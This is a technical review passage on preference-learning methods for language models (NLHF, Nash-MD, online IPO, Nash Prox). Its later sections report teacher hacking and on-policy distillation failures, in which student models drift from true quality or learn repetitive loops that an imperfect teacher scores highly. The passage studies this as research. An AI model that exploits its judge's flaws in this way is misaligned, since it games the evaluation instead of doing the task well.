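One doubt about NLHF is whether preferences are cyclic often enough to matter. Munos and colleagues acknowledge a long dispute over whether individuals have cyclic preferences, and argue mainly from the cycles that can appear in a group's preferences. Something similar may happen inside the language models that now often replace human judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's apparently incoherent choices can come from a mixture of several coherent rankings. There is less evidence that cycles are common in human data. To test models of cyclic preferences, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) had to construct cycles from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. Many real cycles may also be too weak to matter, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*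 (2026) gives little weight to cycles in which the preference between one pair of responses is close to 50/50.

NLHF also applies when preferences contain no cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if one response beats every other in a majority of comparisons, the unregularised equilibrium gives that response. NLHF can also differ from RLHF when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, if the choice of policies is restricted. Munos and colleagues construct an example in which the preferred policy beats the one with the highest average reward, but only 50.5% of the time.

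*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) goes further and classifies Nash-MD as algebraically equivalent to DPO, with IPO in a separate class. This result assumes that Nash-MD's comparisons depend only on differences between scores, which a general preference model does not require.

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium policy gives varying answers to the same prompt. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model trained on cyclic preferences over three colours named each about 33% of the time. That seems reasonable for a question of taste, but less so where users expect a consistent answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defends mixing by noting that it reflects an unresolved disagreement in the population.

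The mixture does not represent groups in proportion to their size, though. In the three-group example, the smallest group, with 23.3% of the population, favours y2, yet y2 gets a probability of 38.3%. The group that favours y3 makes up 38.3% of the population, but y3 gets only 23.3%. When there is an overall winner, a minority of 49% may get nothing. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that aims for proportionality.

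Sampling exactly from the geometric mixture would require adding up probabilities over every possible response, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This means running both models for every token the opponent writes, but only during training, since users receive answers from the trained policy alone. Mixing by token also produces a somewhat different distribution from the one in the theorem, and they leave the size of the difference to future work.

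### Average benefit to diverse users

The strongest independent argument for NLHF comes from Gölz and colleagues. In their analysis, each user has a score between 0 and 1 for every response and follows their own Bradley-Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average score any policy could achieve to the average score of the policy the method produces. All policies must stay within the same KL distance of the reference policy.

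If a user would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, NLHF's distortion is at most 2.34, which means users get at least 43% of the best achievable average score. No method can guarantee more when each user supplies a single comparison and there are many possible responses. RLHF and DPO have no comparable guarantee, and their distortion can grow exponentially as users more consistently choose the response they score higher.

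The proof uses an example with three responses, a, b and c. Most users like c best, get a little from a and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. The majority prefers a to b 73% of the time. But nearly all comparisons in the data involve c, and because of the minority, b does slightly better against c than a does. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference policy hardly ever produces c, the trained policy can in practice choose only between a and b, and RLHF picks b. NLHF avoids this mistake because it uses the direct comparison between a and b.

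These are worst-case results about one prompt at a time, and they concern average benefit rather than fairness to any group. Gölz and colleagues did not test them on real users. Their example also needs a dataset very different from what the reference policy would generate, and they leave open how much better RLHF would do if the two matched. They give no bound for IPO under a KL limit.

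## Does it matter whether a model learns from fresh or fixed data?

IPO began as a method for fixed datasets, while Nash-MD generates new responses throughout training. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, showed that the two are closely related, because IPO targets the same equilibrium as NLHF when the current policy generates its training data. Calandriello and Daniel Guo shared first authorship of the paper, which came out in March 2024.

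### How online IPO becomes self-play

With a fixed dataset written by a policy μ, the policy that IPO aims for is

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ)

where P(y ≻ μ) is the average win rate of y against μ's responses. Online IPO keeps the same squared loss, but the current policy writes both responses in every pair and a preference model judges them. Training can then settle only at a policy that is optimal for the data it generates itself:

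π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

A policy that satisfies this equation is the best reply to itself in the regularised preference game, which makes it the equilibrium.

The earlier example with three groups of annotators shows how much this can change. Suppose that ε = 0.1, τ = 0.01 and the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability. Offline IPO, trained on a dataset with equal numbers of each response, learns to give y1 92% of the time, because y1 has the highest average win rate. Online IPO cannot stay at this policy, because nearly all the new pairs would contain y1, which loses to y2 61.7% of the time. Training would therefore shift probability towards y2. The fixed point of online IPO gives y1 39% of the time, y2 37% and y3 23%.

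The two methods also follow the same path on average. If y beats y′ with probability p, the two possible outcomes of the comparison together push h, the shift in the log-odds, towards (p − 1/2)/τ. The gradient for the pair is therefore proportional to

[h − (p − 1/2)/τ] · [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Averaged over all the pairs the policy writes, this becomes a constant multiple of

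average, over y drawn from π, of ∇log π(y) · [τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − P(y ≻ π)]

Gradient descent along this direction is self-play, since it raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus the KL penalty. The remaining terms cancel because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The average is generally not zero over another model's responses, so the equivalence depends on fresh data.

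Online DPO's solution does not generally match the game's equilibrium. With two responses, they match only if people prefer each response half the time. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF solution remains a stationary point of online DPO, so fresh data need not change DPO's solution.

Calandriello and colleagues also proposed IPO-MD, which draws both responses from Nash-MD's geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. At β = 0 it is online IPO, and at β = 1 it learns only from the reference policy's responses. For any β, IPO-MD and Nash-MD have the same fixed point, although their updates differ. At that point the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with regularisation strength τ/(1 − β), which is 1.14 for τ = 1 and β = 0.125. The trained policy lies somewhat further from the reference than the mixture does.

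### The 2024 comparison

In the experiment, a policy with 770 million parameters learned to summarise articles. A three-billion-parameter preference model judged the new pairs of summaries. It had been trained on the 92,820 human comparisons used in the NLHF experiment, so the "fresh" data contained new summaries but no new human judgements.

The team saved a checkpoint of each run every 2,000 steps, up to step 30,000, and used PaLM 2 to compare each checkpoint's summaries with those of one fixed RLHF model. They then retrained each method's best configuration with three random seeds and compared every seed of one method with every seed of another, using 2,000 prompts per comparison. The table gives the average of the nine comparisons for each pair of methods, with the standard deviation in brackets. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) is similar to DPO but uses a different loss.

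| Opponent | Online IPO's win rate | IPO-MD's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% (2.4) | – |
| Online DPO | 60.8% (3.8) | 60.0% (2.8) |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% (2.5) | 59.4% (2.0) |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% (3.0) | 60.8% (2.6) |
| RLHF | 79.1% (1.2) | 77.8% (0.4) |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were statistically indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the other methods. Their lead over RLHF is probably exaggerated, though, because the team chose the RLHF model by its results against the starting model after 10,000 steps, but chose the settings for every other method by how well they beat that RLHF model.

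Online IPO's lead over Nash-MD is puzzling, since Nash-MD with a small β has nearly the same expected gradient. Online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, while Nash-MD adjusts only one. Adjusting both can make the gradient less noisy, but the paper proves this only under an extra condition. A larger difference is that Nash-MD ran at τ = 0.008, the value from the earlier NLHF experiment, and online IPO at τ = 1, so the two runs were training toward the equilibria of very different games.

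Online IPO and online DPO did significantly better than their offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues point out that the setting strongly favours online training, because the starting model could already write good summaries and so produced useful data from the first step. The online runs also used sixteen chips, while the offline runs used eight.

### Nash Prox and the second anchor

In self-play, the opponent changes with every update, and so does the best reply to it. When τ is small, a slight change in the opponent can change the best reply a great deal. Tiapkin and colleagues analysed what this does to online IPO when the policy is a model with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. They proved that it converges if

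τ · m ≥ G²

Here G limits how quickly the policy's probabilities change with its parameters, and m measures how large the gradient stays while the policy can still be improved.

They leave open whether online IPO needs this condition or only their proof does. The condition is demanding because, with the constants in their appendix, τ would have to be about 13 for a policy choosing among just three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. Their language-model experiments used values between 0.001 and 0.1. In a simulated game of rock-paper-scissors at τ = 0.01, online IPO was less stable than their method, though neither improved steadily.

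The remedy is a second KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a recent copy of itself. In the theoretical version, training runs in rounds. Each round solves the game with an extra penalty of weight τ/η for moving away from the previous round's policy, and the solution becomes the anchor for the next round. If η is small enough, the combined penalty meets the stability condition even when τ alone does not. The extra penalty doesn't change the policy that training converges to, because once the policy stops changing, it matches its anchor and the extra penalty is zero.

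The extra stability slows training. With exact solutions, the bound on the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + η/2 per round. If the second penalty is ten times as strong as the first, η is 0.1 and halving the bound takes about 14 rounds.

Nash Prox, the practical version, has no separate rounds, and its second anchor is a moving average of the model's past weights, which needs some additional memory. In the best language-model run, τ was 0.001 and the second penalty was 0.01. Their sum is far below what the theorem would require even for three responses, so the proof motivates Nash Prox but doesn't guarantee that it converges in practice.

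For that experiment, Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model, on about 80,200 prompts. Gemma-2-2B judged the pairs during training, and the larger Gemma-3-27B compared the finished models. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4%. Online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, the reverse of the 2024 order. All three beat the starting model more than 93% of the time.

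The team left out Nash-MD because it was too slow. They estimated that it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, mainly to sample from the geometric mixture. The methods they ran took about 11 hours on three GPUs. IPO-MD samples from the same mixture, so it would probably have been slow too.

### Why the two tests disagree

| | 2024 test | Nash Prox test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarising articles | Answering varied prompts |
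| Policy size | 770 million parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Final judge | PaLM 2 | Gemma-3-27B |
| τ tried for IPO and DPO | 0.1 to 10 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Best τ for online IPO | 1 | 0.01 |
| Best τ for online DPO | 5 | 0.01 |
| Online IPO's win rate against online DPO | 60.8% | 47.2% |

The searches for τ overlapped only at 0.1, so the second test did not include the values that had worked best in the first. τ also has a different effect in each method. For a response that wins 80% of the time, the target is h = 1.39/τ in DPO and h = 0.3/τ in IPO. DPO therefore needs a larger τ to stay equally close to the reference policy, which is consistent with the best values in the 2024 test, 5 for DPO and 1 for IPO. The second search changed τ by a factor of ten at each step, which was too coarse to detect a difference of that size.

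Chance could also explain the reversal. When online IPO was compared with online DPO in 2024, the standard deviation between runs was 3.8 points, more than online DPO's 2.8-point lead in the later test. Tiapkin and colleagues compared one selected model per method, so their 1.7-point margin of error covers noise in the judging but not variation between training runs. Nash Prox's 6.3-point lead over online IPO is stronger evidence. However, Nash Prox has an additional setting, the speed at which its second anchor moves, and the team tried three values for it, which gave them more chances to find a good configuration.

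The win rates also depend on how the judge's inconsistent verdicts are handled. Gemma-3-27B judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and on average about 40% of its verdicts changed with the order. The team dropped those comparisons. Counting them as ties would have lowered Nash Prox's win rate against online IPO from 56.3% to about 54%. The 2024 paper does not mention a similar check on PaLM 2.

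In both tests, the model that judged the final results had also been used to help choose the settings. Such a test can still show that a policy's improvement carries over from the model that judged it in training to another one. The check is weaker when the judges are similar, and in the Nash Prox test the policy and both judges came from the Gemma family. No humans rated the results, so neither test settles whether people would prefer online IPO's answers to online DPO's.

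### Teacher hacking

The choice between fresh and fixed data also arises in distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the word probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher is itself an imperfect model of good answers. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can move closer to the teacher during training while moving further from the true distribution of answers, which they call teacher hacking. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student also stops getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

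Nobody can measure the distance to the true distribution in real use, so the team used an "oracle" model with three billion parameters in place of that distribution. The teacher and the student first learned from a small set of the oracle's answers, then the student learned only from the teacher. In the main experiment, the teacher had 800 million parameters and the student 250 million, and the task was to summarise articles from 200,000 prompts.

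When the student trained on one fixed teacher response per prompt for 50 passes through the data, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The rise was fairly small. On the paper's plot, the distance to the oracle stays between roughly 18.8 and 19.8, while the distance to the teacher falls from about 13 to 9. The same pattern appeared in translation and instruction following, and with other loss functions.

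With fresh responses in every pass, both distances kept falling whether the teacher or the student wrote the responses, so the benefit did not depend on the student seeing its own mistakes. Over 50 passes, fresh generation supplies ten million responses instead of 200,000, and Tiapkin and colleagues identify data diversity as the key factor. They also found a warning sign of hacking that is visible without an oracle. With fresh data, the distance to the teacher followed a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but with fixed data it left that line when hacking began.

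Several cheaper measures also helped:

- Stopping after one to three passes, when the distance to the oracle was still stable.
- Using more prompts. With the number of responses held at 200,000, the student did worse when they came from half or a fifth as many prompts. In translation this made almost no difference, perhaps because the sentences were short and similar to begin with.
- Storing two or three teacher responses per prompt instead of one.
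- Mixing in some fresh data. When the student wrote 10% of the training batches, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% teacher hacking disappeared.

### When fresh data are not enough

Developers now often use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) explain that this is appealing because a student that sees only the teacher's text gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes. But the teacher may also continue poorly after those mistakes. In *Less is More* (2026), a teacher's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 51.8% when it continued from the first 300 tokens of a student's answer.

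Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found a form of teacher hacking that occurs with fresh data. Their student models learned to repeat themselves, in one case writing "I hope it is correct" 149 times. A repeated phrase makes the next repetition easy to predict, so the teacher also gives it a high probability. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. During training, the share of answers with such loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

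In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers to competition mathematics problems reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers reached the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive. Even before training, the teacher's scores had favoured the student's rare long and repetitive answers, so a model that writes well can still be a poor judge of another model's text. The student's accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%.

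The outcome depends heavily on which student and teacher are paired. With a different student and a teacher derived from the same model, Cui and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition. The best-performing teacher in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) was the least effective, so a stronger teacher does not guarantee a better result. Some errors in the teacher's scores may be harmless. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports that students improved at about the same rate whether or not their training data contained noisy scores.

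*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) describes students whose success rates peaked and then fell. On tasks the teacher never solved, success rates fell by 27.4 points for a Qwen student and 22.1 for a Gemma student, while rates on tasks the teacher always solved stayed near their peak.

The 2025 result came from a setting where loops were less likely, so these failures do not refute it. Teacher and student had both learned from the same oracle before distillation, and summaries were at most 128 tokens long. The student that collapsed in the Qwen3-4B experiment had no such preparation and could write up to 8,192 tokens. When Cui and colleagues started from a student already fine-tuned on example answers, it did not collapse, and average accuracy on four mathematics tests reached 16.4% instead of 10.2%. Leaving answers that hit the length limit out of the training loss raised the average from 10.2%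 to 13.2%.
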